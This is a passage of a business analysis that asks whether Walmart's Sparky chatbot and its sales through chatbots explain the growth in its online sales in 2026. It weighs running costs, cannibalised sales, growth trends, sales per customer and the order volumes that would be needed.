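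The model also leaves out the cost of running Sparky, which Walmart pays even when nobody buys. If one in 20 people who see a product opens Sparky, and each conversation costs Walmart four cents, the return per item shown falls by 0.2 cents. That is small compared with 9.2 cents, but it matters more if the real return is closer to one cent.

Some people who buy through Sparky would have bought the same thing in Walmart's app. If half of them would have, Walmart gains half the modeled amount.

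### Online sales growth

Walmart's US online sales rose 23% from August to October 2026, D'Innocenzio reported. They had grown faster in the same months of 2025, by 28%, according to StatementDog's *沃爾瑪 (WMT) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Walmart did not yet sell anything through a chatbot then, so it would be a mistake to credit the 2026 growth to ChatGPT or Gemini.

Growth slowed gradually in the quarters in between. It was 27% in the quarter to January and again in the quarter to April, which Inside Retail's *How Walmart turned delivery speed into its big advantage* covered, then 24% in the quarter to July.

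The slower growth doesn't mean that Sparky hurt sales, because a larger business has to add more sales to grow by the same percentage. If online sales were $100 in the autumn quarter of 2024, 28% growth took them to $128 a year later, and 23% growth took them to about $157 in 2026. Walmart added about $29 in the second year, slightly more than the $28 it added in the first.

Many other things could explain the growth. In the quarter to July, sales delivered from Walmart's stores to customers' homes rose by more than 40%, marketplace sales rose by more than 50%, and the fastest deliveries grew by 48%. Walmart also had more than 11,000 temporary price cuts in place. Walmart's American online sales had by then grown by more than 20% for ten quarters in a row, a run that began more than a year before Sparky existed.

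Most of that quarter's growth came from having more customers. The average number of online customers per week rose 20% while sales rose 24%, so sales per weekly customer rose by only about 3%. If Sparky were making many orders 40% larger, sales per customer would probably have risen more. But new customers might spend less than established ones, which would hide some of the effect.

Some of the online growth also replaced sales in stores. Comparable store sales, which exclude the effect of opening or closing stores, fell slightly in the same quarter. Rainey blamed the drop mainly on new limits on drug prices. But a customer who orders detergent through Sparky instead of buying it in a store adds to online sales without buying anything more from Walmart.

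A chatbot would also have to generate a lot of sales to noticeably change these totals. Walmart's worldwide online sales passed $150 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, so one extra percentage point of growth requires $1.5 billion in additional sales. At $60 an order, that is 25 million extra orders a year. The 973 shopping websites that Kaiser and Schulze studied received just over 50,000 orders from visitors who came from ChatGPT in the year to July 2025. ChatGPT's shopping features have improved since then, and Walmart is far larger than those websites combined, but it would need about 500 times as many orders to add one percentage point.
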